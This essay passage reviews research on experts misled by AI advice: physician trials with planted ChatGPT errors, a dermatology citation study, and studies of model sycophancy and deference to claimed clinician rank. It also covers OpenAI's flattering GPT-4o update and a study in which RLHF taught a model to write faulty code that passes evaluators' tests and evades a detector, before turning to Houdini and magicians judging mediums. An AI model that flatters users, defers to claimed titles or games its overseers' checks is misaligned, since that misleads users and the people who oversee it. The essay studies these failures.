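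The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. One group could consult ChatGPT's own recommendations, while the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the use of evidence and the proposed next steps.

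Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group named the right diagnosis as most likely in 90.5% of cases, and the second in 76.1%. These averages understate the harm from a planted error, because both groups had sound advice in the other three cases. If the two groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice must have lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared.

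The trial shows that a medical degree and a course on AI did not prevent physicians from being misled by the errors. It does not show whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have without ChatGPT, because both groups could use it. The trial also had no lay participants, so it cannot show how much the physicians' medical knowledge protected them.

An experiment at Columbia University compared physicians with lay people. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's article about the work, a language model's explanations improved lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale, and resistance to such advice grew with clinical experience. This is close to the comparison that nobody made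 at Leipzig, and it counts against the idea that expert training makes people easier to mislead.

The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. A physician can be much harder to mislead than a patient and still make mistakes because of a planted error. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues also chose when to consult ChatGPT. If they did so mostly in the cases that puzzled them, they saw its advice when they were least sure of their own view, which is when Jones and colleagues found people easiest to persuade.

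Some of the harm seems avoidable. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a traffic light with a score for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

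The warnings may have prompted physicians to use what they already knew. They may also simply have shown physicians which advice to ignore. The traffic light was based on scores from three other language models, so the warning would fail if those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

### Dermatologists and cited evidence

Many medical AI systems now cite their sources so that physicians can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians use such citations. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers from the passages it finds. They tested it with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after specialist training.

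Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and judged whether each passage supported that answer. They could then keep or change their original answer, and never learned which answer was correct.

With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions a second time. Even so, the benefit is large, and a clinic that looked only at average accuracy would have good reason to want the system.

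The average combines two abilities. The first is adopting the system's advice when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. The second is keeping one's own answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. Someone who always deferred to CORA would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. The physicians scored 64.3% on the first and 64.6% on the second, so they did not defer blindly.

Both figures changed sharply with the citations:

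| Situation | Physician judged that a citation supported CORA's answer | Physician judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, the physicians were much more likely to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong. In 15 of the 23 cases where CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, they gave up a correct answer.

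No passage could have supported a wrong answer, but a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact that decides the question. The physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing. Their expertise may even have contributed, because a specialist can fill in the fact without noticing that it isn't in the passage.

Chanda and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, so the physicians could not have been deferring to a famous guideline. The researchers had also highlighted the relevant sentences, so the physicians were unlikely to have missed important text in a long document. In a clinic, where the names are visible and nothing is highlighted, citations could have more influence or less.

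### What a physician's agreement adds

Suppose a hospital treats a physician's acceptance of CORA's answer as evidence that the answer is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often physicians move to CORA's answer when it is right than when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues do not calculate this ratio, but it follows from their counts:

With apparent support: (93/121) ÷ (15/23) = 0.77 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.2

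Without apparent support: (17/50) ÷ (2/25) = 0.34 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 4.3

The 15 and the 2 are the cases in which a physician gave up a correct answer, and the calculation assumes that the physician then switched to CORA's answer. A ratio of 1 would mean that a physician's change of mind gave no information about whether CORA was right, so a ratio of 1.2 means it gave very little.

The same counts can show how much the hospital would learn from a physician's agreement with CORA. They cover the cases in which only one of the two was right at first. When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). It was right in 93 of the 108 cases in which the physician then switched to its answer (86%), so the hospital would have learned almost nothing from the physician's agreement. When no citation seemed to support the answer, CORA was right in 50 of 75 cases (67%), but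 in 17 of the 19 in which the physician switched (89%).

A likely explanation is that physicians who saw a supporting citation relied on it, so their agreement mostly repeated what the citation had already indicated. This was reasonable, because on the questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But experts are asked for a second opinion, and an expert who accepts an answer because its citation looks convincing has not provided much of one. Physicians who switched without seeing any support presumably had some other reason, such as remembering a fact when they read CORA's answer.

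These ratios are rough. The physicians decided which answers had support after seeing the answers. A physician already inclined to accept an answer may have been readier to find support for it in the passages, so the judgement of support could partly be a result of persuasion. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that would deal with this problem, in which researchers pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it. The two groups of questions may also have differed in difficulty, and the counts are small. The ratio of 4.3 depends on two cases out of 25, and with four it would have been about 2.1.

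The counts also show how well the physicians oversaw CORA. They imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, about five points better than the physicians did with its help. Of the 92 decisions CORA got wrong, the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31. Their first answer had been right in 48 of the 92, but they gave it up in 17 of those. In the other 44, their first answer had also been wrong.

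The physicians also made the opposite mistake. In 61 cases they kept a wrong answer although CORA had given them the right one, which lowered their scores far more than the 17 right answers they gave up when CORA was wrong. According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together, so physicians who oversee it could make care worse. The physicians in the CORA study would have scored higher if they had accepted every answer, but then they would have caught none of CORA's 92 errors.

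## Whether experts notice flattery

The wrong answers in the medical experiments often came with reasons or citations, which a physician could try to check. Flattery gives the physician less to check, because a system can praise a user's reasoning or endorse a view the user already holds without making any new claim about the subject.

### Praise in the opening message

Jones and colleagues had a language model check 3,563 conversations from their four experiments with misleading advisors for 14 features, including flattery, mathematical argument, appeals to authority and false statements. They counted any compliment on the participant's intelligence or reasoning, such as "great logic!", as flattery. Models flattered participants in 33% of their conversations, and human advisors did so in 3%.

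When a model disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them more often in conversations where it used flattery. But the model might have praised participants because they were already starting to agree with it. To address this, the researchers looked only at the model's opening message and controlled for the length of the participant's first message, whether it was a question, and whether it expressed disagreement. In this analysis, flattery was the only tactic that predicted success, with an odds ratio of 2.49. If a participant who received no praise had a 50% chance of switching, one who was praised would have a 71% chance.

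The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they could not show that it caused people to switch. The models may have praised participants who showed signs of being open to persuasion that the controls missed. A model also does not need compliments to persuade people. GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, but it still persuaded most of the participants who disagreed with it.

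GPT-5 also made misleading statements more often than GPT-4.5 when arguing for a false answer (84% of conversations, compared with 66%). These figures are less certain, because human coders often disagreed about what counted as misleading. An overseer who treated compliments as the main warning sign would have judged GPT-5 the safer model. Few of the participants were experts, so the analysis provides little evidence about whether expertise makes people less responsive to praise.

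### Whether people recognise flattery and like it

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who recognised sycophancy partly by its flattering words. They changed the system's instructions, relied on it less or moved to a competitor. A study of people who noticed cannot show how many others did not. Looking for flattering words also catches only open praise, since a system can accept a mistaken assumption without using any.

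Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several, including agreeing with false claims, taking the user's side in a quarrel, and failing to question how the user describes a situation. Someone who is good at noticing when an AI agrees with a false claim might still miss its failure to question their description of a situation.

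Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied what users prefer by making four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The objective version put accuracy ahead of agreement, the ordinary one had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. All four did about equally well on neutral questions but behaved very differently when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

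| Version | Final answers that were correct under pressure | Replies that accepted the user's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 20.3% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 50.5% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 58.8% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 71.6% |

Next, 200 Americans each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. They rated the objective version lowest for respect (3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one). They also trusted it less than the ordinary version (3.73 compared with 4.26). Their ratings of the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones did not detectably differ.

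So people marked down the version that best held its position, but not the one that nearly always gave in. However, the policy questions had no right answers, so nobody saw a model abandon a correct one. The objective version may also have seemed colder, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone.

Earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 1,604 participants, point the same way. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) summarizes the results: sycophantic replies made people more certain that they were in the right, and people rated sycophantic assistants higher for satisfaction and trust.

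Naveed and Fain also compared the ordinary version's feedback on the same piece with and without a remark from the user. Leaving out ties, the feedback was more positive 79.5% of the time when the user claimed to have written the piece, and 94.7% when the user claimed to like it. Both figures were about 65% for the objective version. An expert who asks for comments on her own work, such as a physician sharing her treatment plan, sees only the more positive feedback. Her medical knowledge may help her judge whether the praise is deserved, but she would have to submit the plan as someone else's to find out how much of the praise depended on her saying it was hers.

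### Deference to a title

Experts often tell a system who they are, and this can make it more likely to agree with them. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 308 multiple-choice questions about patients. Each question came with a sentence saying that a clinician had chosen a particular answer. For each question, they varied only the clinician's rank.

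| Model | Clinician's rank | Model switched to the clinician's answer | Model gave the clinician's wrong answer | Change in accuracy when the clinician was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Medical student | 2.0% | 5.9% | −3.2 points |
| GPT-4o | Specialist | 12.8% | 16.7% | +10.1 points |
| Qwen3.7-plus | Medical student | 3.1% | 6.6% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3.7-plus | Specialist | 5.8% | 9.9% | +5.2 points |
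| Claude Sonnet 5 | Medical student | 3.5% | 5.6% | −4.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Specialist | 14.4% | 14.9% | +8.8 points |

The first column of percentages covers only cases where the model, answering alone, had disagreed with the clinician. The second covers every case where the clinician was wrong, including those where the model would have made the same mistake on its own.

All three models deferred more often to specialists than to students, whether the advice was right or wrong. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 even did worse when a student gave them the correct answer than when they received no advice. Some deference is reasonable, since specialists are right more often than students, but the models' only evidence of the clinician's rank was a sentence that anyone could type.

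Arguments swayed GPT-4o much more than claimed authority did. In a further test, GPT-4o first answered correctly and was then told it was wrong. It switched to the wrong answer in 3.8% of cases when the challenger claimed professional authority but gave no argument, in 31.2% when the challenger gave a plausible invented argument but claimed no authority, and in 38.7% when the challenger did both. Claiming authority did not help when a challenger repeated an objection for ten turns. GPT-4o changed a correct answer in 8.3% of cases when the challenger claimed to be a senior physician, and in 22.7% when the challenger only expressed disagreement.

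These results make the title itself seem less important. But a specialist can probably argue more plausibly for a wrong diagnosis than a student can, so expertise may influence a model through the argument as well as the title.

Newer models can be much harder to sway. For their PARROT benchmark, Celebi and colleagues asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a false claim from a supposed expert. In the medical questions, for example, the expert was an experienced physician who was confident that a wrong option was right. GPT-4 gave the expert's wrong answer 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. GPT-5 gave the expert's wrong answer only 4% of the time.

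Celebi and colleagues did not test the same claims without the credentials, so their figures do not separate deference to experts from deference to anyone who sounds sure. The low figure for GPT-5 also does not show that later models rarely defer. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, gave the specialist's wrong answer about 15% of the time in the study by Zhu and colleagues, though the two sets of questions are not directly comparable.

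### When the expert is mistaken

If a medical student and a specialist each tell GPT-4o that they favour a wrong answer, the model will confirm the specialist's mistake 16.7% of the time and the student's 5.9% of the time, according to figures from Zhu and colleagues. An expert with a mistaken view is therefore nearly three times as likely as a novice to hear it confirmed.

Experts make fewer mistakes, so the model has fewer chances to confirm one. If the student is wrong in 40% of cases and the specialist in 15%, the student hears a false confirmation in about 2.4% of all cases and the specialist in about 2.5%. In this example, the model's deference cancels the specialist's advantage in avoiding false confirmations. To hear fewer of them than the student, the specialist would have to be wrong only about a third as often.

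The model's agreement is also weaker evidence for the specialist. As with the physicians who used CORA, what matters is how much more often the model agrees with a right answer than with a wrong one, and the results of Zhu and colleagues imply this ratio. GPT-4o answered 71.4% of the questions correctly without advice, so it agreed with a student's right answer 68.2% of the time and with a specialist's 81.5% of the time:

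Student: 68.2 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 11.6

Specialist: 81.5 ÷ 16.7 ≈ 4.9

The ratio falls from 13.7 to 6.0 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 11.5 to 8.1 for Qwen3.7-plus. GPT-4o's ratio of 4.9 is still useful. A specialist who was 80% sure of a diagnosis could reasonably be 95% sure after GPT-4o agreed, compared with 98% if it had responded to her as it would to a student. In practice the ratios are probably lower, because experts tend to make tempting mistakes that a model may also make. The study tested models rather than people, so it does not show how much more confident real specialists become when a model agrees with them.

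### The clinician's own ideas, returned as advice

A clinician can influence a model without mentioning rank. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, some at several levels of reasoning, for 21 versions in all, on 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each version first worked on a case alone, then was given the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

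When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the versions included it in their own lists more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain may have been copying. The versions included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average when the clinician had missed it, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting showed no drop. More reasoning also made GPT-5 more resistant but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

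Lopez and colleagues call this "content steering" and warn that clinicians may find it hard to detect. The model presents what looks like a separate analysis with conclusions similar to the clinician's, without complimenting her or saying that it agrees. A clinician watching for flattery may therefore mistake her own idea for a second opinion.

Some of the missed-diagnosis lists also recommended next steps that could harm the patient. On average, the versions repeated 32.1% of the steps that expert raters thought could lead to death. When the researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the figure fell to 5.3%. In the three models where the researchers tested it, telling the model that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy lost to bad input and preserved the benefit of good input. A clinician who is wrong may therefore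 get better advice by admitting doubt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of the flattering ChatGPT update that it released despite its testers' unease. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it paid too much attention to short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, from 2 May, it adds that the update combined the new reward from users' ratings with fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and that each change had looked beneficial when tested individually.

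The trial before release recorded users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. A flattering model should do well on all of these. None of the automated tests used in the release decision measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

The expert testers were experienced designers of model behaviour. Some vaguely felt that something was off, and some worried about a change in tone and style. When OpenAI decided to launch, it had only these impressions to weigh against the good results.

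The company completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The episode provides some evidence that experts can sense flattery. A few testers had misgivings about a fault that the automated tests and trial users had missed. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the numbers over the testers' misgivings.

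However, the testers thought the problem was one of style, which made their warning hard to act on. The AI newsletter Interconnects observed that odd models are common during development, that it is hard to work out what is wrong with them, and that relying on such impressions feels risky. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how reliably a tester's doubts indicate a real problem.

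After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some releases early. These early trials may do less to catch flattery, because people who volunteer to try a new chatbot may be the most inclined to enjoy it.

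### Faults that pass an expert's checks

Training on approval can also adapt a system's work to the way its judges check it. In the second part of the disputed 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which was about programming, the evaluators were ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

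In a pilot study, such evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After this training, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although hardly any more were correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests, were harder to read, and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

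This part of the study has held up better under criticism than the part about stories. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut off the text of roughly a third of the programming problems. It also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But in a longer version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. That version also includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that training software commonly cuts texts short and that real judges rarely have time to check a long document in full.

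The model in the experiment was small and is now long out of date. Rewarding it for passing harder tests would also have removed much of the incentive to write such programs. The result still shows how a skilled judge's habits can become the standard a system learns to meet.

Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising when a model was writing flawed code, if researchers had deliberately trained the model to do so. But it did no better than chance on the programs and answers of the models trained for approval.

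## Whether magicians judge better than scientists

A domain expert's checks lose much of their value once training has adapted a system's work to pass them. One response is to bring in a specialist in deception. Wundt thought only conjurors were fit to judge mediums, and the Houdini rule is named after a magician who identified a medium's tricks. But the record of that investigation is less clear-cut than the rule suggests, and other skilled conjurors vouched for mediums who cheated.

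### The committee and its hosts

In December 1922, Scientific American offered $2,500 to the first person to produce a visible psychic effect under test conditions. The winner had to satisfy at least four of the five judges. Psi Encyclopedia's *Mina Stinson Crandon (Margery)* lists them as William McDougall, head of psychology at Harvard; the physicist Daniel Comstock; Walter Franklin Prince, research officer of the American Society for Psychical Research; Hereward Carrington, a psychical researcher with experience of stage magic; and Harry Houdini. J. Malcolm Bird, an editor at the magazine, organised the sittings.

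Their most promising candidate was Mina Crandon, whom the magazine called "Margery" to protect her privacy. She was married to a prominent Boston surgeon, did not want the money, and had no known links with magicians who could have taught her tricks. At her sittings, most of them in the dark, furniture moved and an electric bell rang inside a closed box. A hoarse voice, supposedly that of her dead brother Walter, gave the sitters orders.

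The Crandons asked the committee to come to them, and Bird and Carrington lived in their house for weeks. CICAP's *Houdini v. The Blond Witch of Lime Street*, an account from an Italian sceptics' organisation, adds that Carrington borrowed money from Dr Crandon, that Bird received a blank cheque for his expenses, and that Carrington and Mina Crandon had an affair that became known only many years later. Prince and Houdini each stayed in a hotel. Houdini had dinner with the Crandons, but he wrote that nobody could live in a man's house, eat with him often and then judge him impartially.

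Houdini learned of the sittings from the magazine. In June 1924 Bird wrote to him that the plan had been to leave him out unless the case looked genuine or involved "a type of fraud which our other Committeemen could not deal with". This plan required the other judges to recognise when a fraud was too good for them, but a fraud that good would have convinced them. A hospital would have the same problem if it called in a specialist in deception only when its physicians felt suspicious.

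### The ankle and the bell

Houdini first sat with Crandon on 23 July 1924, after she had given the committee dozens of sittings. PBS's *Margery Pamphlet* reprints part of the account he published that November. The box with the bell was 14 inches long and contained batteries, and pressing its lid completed the circuit. At earlier sittings the bell had rung while people on either side held Crandon's hands and kept their feet against hers.

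This time the box stood between Houdini's feet. He sat on Crandon's left, held her left hand, and pressed his bare right ankle against her left one. He had worn a rubber bandage below that knee all day, so the leg was swollen and tender. In the dark he felt her ankle slide along his in small jerks. She invited him to press harder to be sure her ankle was there, and when he did, he felt it slide another half inch. Each time the bell rang, he felt the tendons in her leg tighten.

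At the next night's sitting, in Comstock's hotel, the bell was silent at first. Crandon complained that the buckle of Houdini's garter was hurting her. Houdini found that it had caught her stocking, took the garter off, and felt her leg stretch again as the bell rang. This is the best evidence in his pamphlet, because the bell was silent while her foot was accidentally caught and rang once it was free, but it depends on his word.

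On the same night, Walter's voice ordered everyone to move back from the table so that he could gather force. Houdini let go of the hand of Orson Munn, the magazine's publisher, felt under the table, and found Crandon's head pushing it up. She had room to bend down because the others had moved back.

Houdini had to infer how Crandon did another trick. On the first night, Bird left the room to look for a luminous plaque, which freed her right hand and foot. The wooden cabinet behind her crashed over, and she gave Houdini both her hands and both her feet to hold. Walter's voice announced that a megaphone was in the air and asked where to throw it. Houdini said to throw it towards him, and it landed at his feet. He concluded that while she was free, Crandon had put the megaphone on her head like a dunce's cap and kicked the cabinet over, and that she then threw the megaphone by jerking her head.

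Houdini had performed acts in which a magician finds a hidden object by feeling the tiny muscular movements of someone who knows where it is. The same skill helped him detect movements in Crandon's wrist and ankle. He also suspected particular limbs and had arranged beforehand to feel whether they moved.

### The verdict and the charges against Houdini

In February 1925 four of the five judges voted against giving Crandon the prize. The New York Times' *'Margery's' Spirits Fail to Win Prize* (1925) reported that Prince, McDougall and Comstock denied that Houdini had exposed anything. Prince and McDougall said that they could not explain everything they had seen, but that ordinary means could have produced all of it. The verdict was narrower than Scientific American's later account, which is that the committee came to share Houdini's view that Crandon was "all fraud".

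Carrington was the only judge who thought her genuine. The two members with experience of conjuring therefore disagreed completely, while the three without it withheld the prize even though they had not found the tricks. McDougall had written to Dr Crandon in November 1923, eight months before Houdini's first sitting, that he was inclined to put everything down to normal causes. In January 1925 he told Dr Crandon that he was strongly disposed to believe in her, either because he was wavering or to be diplomatic. But three weeks later he said publicly that his suspicion had become almost irresistible.

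Bird made the case against Houdini in The New York Times' *Challenge Houdini Story of Margery* (1925). He said that Houdini had signed two statements describing effects under perfect control, that Munn had also had a hand under the moving table and found nothing suspicious, and that Houdini had insisted on darkness when Crandon offered to sit in red light. Bird also asked why Houdini had not exposed Margery on the spot. This question is less awkward for Houdini than the signed statements, because he had already answered it in his pamphlet. He had whispered to Munn that he wanted to denounce her, and Munn had told him to wait.

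The committee had meant to keep Houdini's findings from the Crandons, but Bird told them. When the sittings resumed in August, Houdini brought a large wooden box that enclosed Crandon up to the neck. On the first night, the lid came open and the bell rang. On the second, Walter's voice accused Houdini of having a ruler planted in the box to incriminate her, and a search turned up a folding ruler. Houdini said she had smuggled it in to reach the bell through the opening for her neck.

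Houdini's assistant, Jim Collins, swore that he had not put the ruler there. A later biography quotes Collins as admitting that he had put it there on Houdini's orders. The magic historian Milbourne Christopher thought this was fiction, because the story came from a magician who had just read Houdini's low opinion of him as an investigator. Arthur Conan Doyle, the novelist and a committed spiritualist, reported that another sitter saw Houdini pass his hand along Crandon's arm and into the box. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Harry Houdini*, Doyle also blamed Houdini for a pencil eraser that had jammed the bell at an earlier sitting. Doyle was not at the sittings and relied on notes.

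Nobody has settled who planted the ruler or the eraser. Houdini had a strong interest in the outcome. He had told Bird that a scientist could recover from a mistake, but that endorsing a fraud would ruin his own reputation. He had also guaranteed in advance that he would expose the medium if she was cheating. If he did plant evidence, the committee that hired him to detect deception needed someone to watch him too.

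For the last sitting, on 27 August, Comstock built a simpler restraint. Crandon and an investigator put their feet in a low box with a board locked over their knees, and the investigator held her hands. The box's sides were open, so she could not complain that it was blocking psychic forces. Nothing happened during the sitting. The physicist's device had worked better than the escape artist's, though one blank sitting is weak evidence because mediums often had blank sittings.

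### Catching her without a magician

Houdini was probably right about the foot, because people with no background in magic later saw it. In 1925 five Harvard graduate students put luminous bands on the Crandons' wrists and ankles. Over the first six sittings, they came closer to believing in Mrs Crandon. At the seventh, one student saw one of her ankle bands lying on the floor, and another saw a glowing ring that a human foot seemed to be gripping. Dr Crandon replied that the bands were too large and might have slipped off.

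The next year the psychologist J. B. Rhine attended one sitting and saw Crandon's foot kick a megaphone, outlined against a luminous plaque. He wrote that he and his wife did "not possess any skill or training in trickery". Bird added further support in 1930, telling the American Society for Psychical Research that in the summer of 1924 Crandon had privately asked him to ring the bell himself if nothing else happened.

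Some of the strongest evidence against Crandon came from domain experts. Eric Dingwall, a British researcher whom Bird called a magician, held 13 official sittings in early 1925. He wrote that the effects were "by far the finest that I have ever seen". They included a clammy material, supposedly ectoplasm, that seemed to come from Crandon's body. Dingwall's doubts grew, and his photographs of the material showed ring-shaped markings like the cartilage in a windpipe. Harvard biologists who examined the photographs concluded that the material was animal lung tissue.

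Walter's voice also offered thumbprints in dental wax as proof of his identity. E. E. Dudley, a supporter who was cataloguing the prints, compared them with those of people who had attended sittings. The wax prints matched those of Crandon's dentist, who had supplied the wax and pressed his own thumbs into a piece to show her how it worked. Some of her defenders accused Dudley of switching the prints, but an independent expert confirmed the match.

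These experts could examine something that stayed still, in good light and away from Crandon, so the biologists did not need to know how she had hidden the tissue, and Dudley did not need to see what happened in the dark.

Restraints did not always stop the effects. In 1926 investigators led by the psychologist Henry McComas bound Crandon with wire and padlocked a collar around her neck, but the furniture still shook and the bell still rang. McComas then used illusionists' methods to stage his own sittings for members of the American Society for Psychical Research whom Crandon had convinced. Fifteen of them signed a statement that they knew of no normal way to produce what they had seen. This showed that such a statement was poor evidence for a psychic power, though it did not show how Crandon produced her effects.

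### The conjurors who vouched

Samuel Bellachini, a conjuror who performed for the court in Berlin, tested Slade and signed a notarised declaration in December 1877 that sleight of hand could not explain the results. Slade's defenders could cite this declaration when Wundt attacked the Leipzig sittings in 1879.

Wundt answered that only sceptical conjurors counted. Under this standard, a conjuror who finds no trick can be dismissed as not sceptical enough, so the judges who count will all report a trick whatever happens at the sitting. Wundt could have given better reasons to discount Bellachini. A stage performer may know little about slate-writing, and Bellachini had not controlled the conditions. But those reasons would apply equally to a conjuror who said that Slade was a fraud without showing how.

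The most instructive disagreement was over Eusapia Palladino, an Italian medium whom investigators had caught cheating at Cambridge in 1895. In 1908 the Society for Psychical Research sent Everard Feilding, W. W. Baggally and Hereward Carrington to Naples to test her. All three were experienced investigators, and Baggally and Carrington were also skilled amateur conjurors. They held her hands and feet during sittings in a hotel room and concluded that trickery could not explain everything they saw. In 1924 Carrington was the only judge to vote for Crandon.

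In New York in 1910, sceptics arranged a sitting differently. While Palladino sat at the table with the sitters, the magician Joseph Rinn and a companion lay on the floor in dark clothes, out of the sitters' view. They reported that she was touching the people on both sides of her with the same foot, so each thought he was controlling a different one. Her other foot was free to tap and lift the table.

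Knowledge of conjuring does not explain the difference, since there were conjurors in both Naples and New York. The Naples investigators sat where a medium expects people to sit and kept track of her feet mainly by feeling them against their own shoes, while Rinn could see them. Her supporters replied that everyone knew she cheated when she could, and that a trick in New York did not prove one in Naples. That is true, but the New York observations show how careful people at the table could feel certain they had hold of both feet when they had only one.

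A reviewer who reads an AI system's answers sees only what the system produces for a reader. People who can see what the system does when nobody seems to be checking have different evidence, even if they know nothing about deception.

### Counting the magicians

George Hansen collected many more cases of this kind in *Magicians Who Endorsed Psychic Phenomena*, an article for a magicians' magazine. He spent eight years in parapsychology laboratories, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *George P Hansen*, and is also a member of the International Brotherhood of Magicians. The Daily Grail quotes him as writing that magicians have special expertise in evaluating some kinds of psychic research. In *Prominent "Psychics"* (2001), a chapter of his book, he acknowledges that nearly all of the best-known psychics have been accused of trickery.

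Several of Hansen's examples are open to dispute. *George P. Hansen*, an anonymous and openly hostile wiki article, objects that Prince, whom Hansen counted as a magician, had no training in magic. It also objects to Hansen's use of Julien Proskauer, who exposed fraudulent mediums. Proskauer did write that some events at séances were inexplicable, but he did so in a list of warnings that nobody has supernatural powers. The article is less convincing when it says that Dingwall was not a magician, since Bird had called him one in 1925. Howard Thurston, a famous stage magician who supported Palladino, is a stronger example, although the article attributes his support to his already being a spiritualist.

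Even if every example were sound, a list of believers could not show how often magicians are fooled, just as a list of converted scientists could not show this for scientists. The psychologist Richard Wiseman surveyed 400 magicians online in 2008, and 83.5% said that psychokinesis, the power to move things with the mind, does not exist. About 66 did not rule it out, so a historian could compile a long list of open-minded magicians even though most of the profession is sceptical.

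The sceptical majority doesn't prove that magicians judge well, either. Someone who calls every medium a fraud will catch every fraudulent one without examining any. Houdini was convinced that spirits could not appear in the physical world, so the committee learned little from his verdict on Crandon that it could not have predicted. His account of the sliding ankle was much more useful, because others could look for the same thing and later did.

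### What magicians know about their audiences

Some psychologists have suggested that magicians, who test their methods on live audiences night after night, understand parts of the mind better than scientists do. For example, by 1905 magicians had published a card trick that works because people miss changes to a scene that briefly disappears from view. Psychologists did not describe this effect, now called change blindness, until the 1990s.

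Kuhn, Pailhes and Cole (2025), in *Expertise in magicians*, tested the idea on 197 magicians with an average of 26.5 years' experience. They first asked how the magicians found out whether their tricks worked. Most relied on audience reactions, and few used questionnaires or focus groups. A performer can see from these reactions that a trick worked, but not why.

The magicians were fairly good at estimating how familiar lay people are with various secret methods. Their estimates differed reliably from the answers of 87 non-magicians on only two methods, invisible thread and memorised cards, and the non-magicians may have misunderstood the second.

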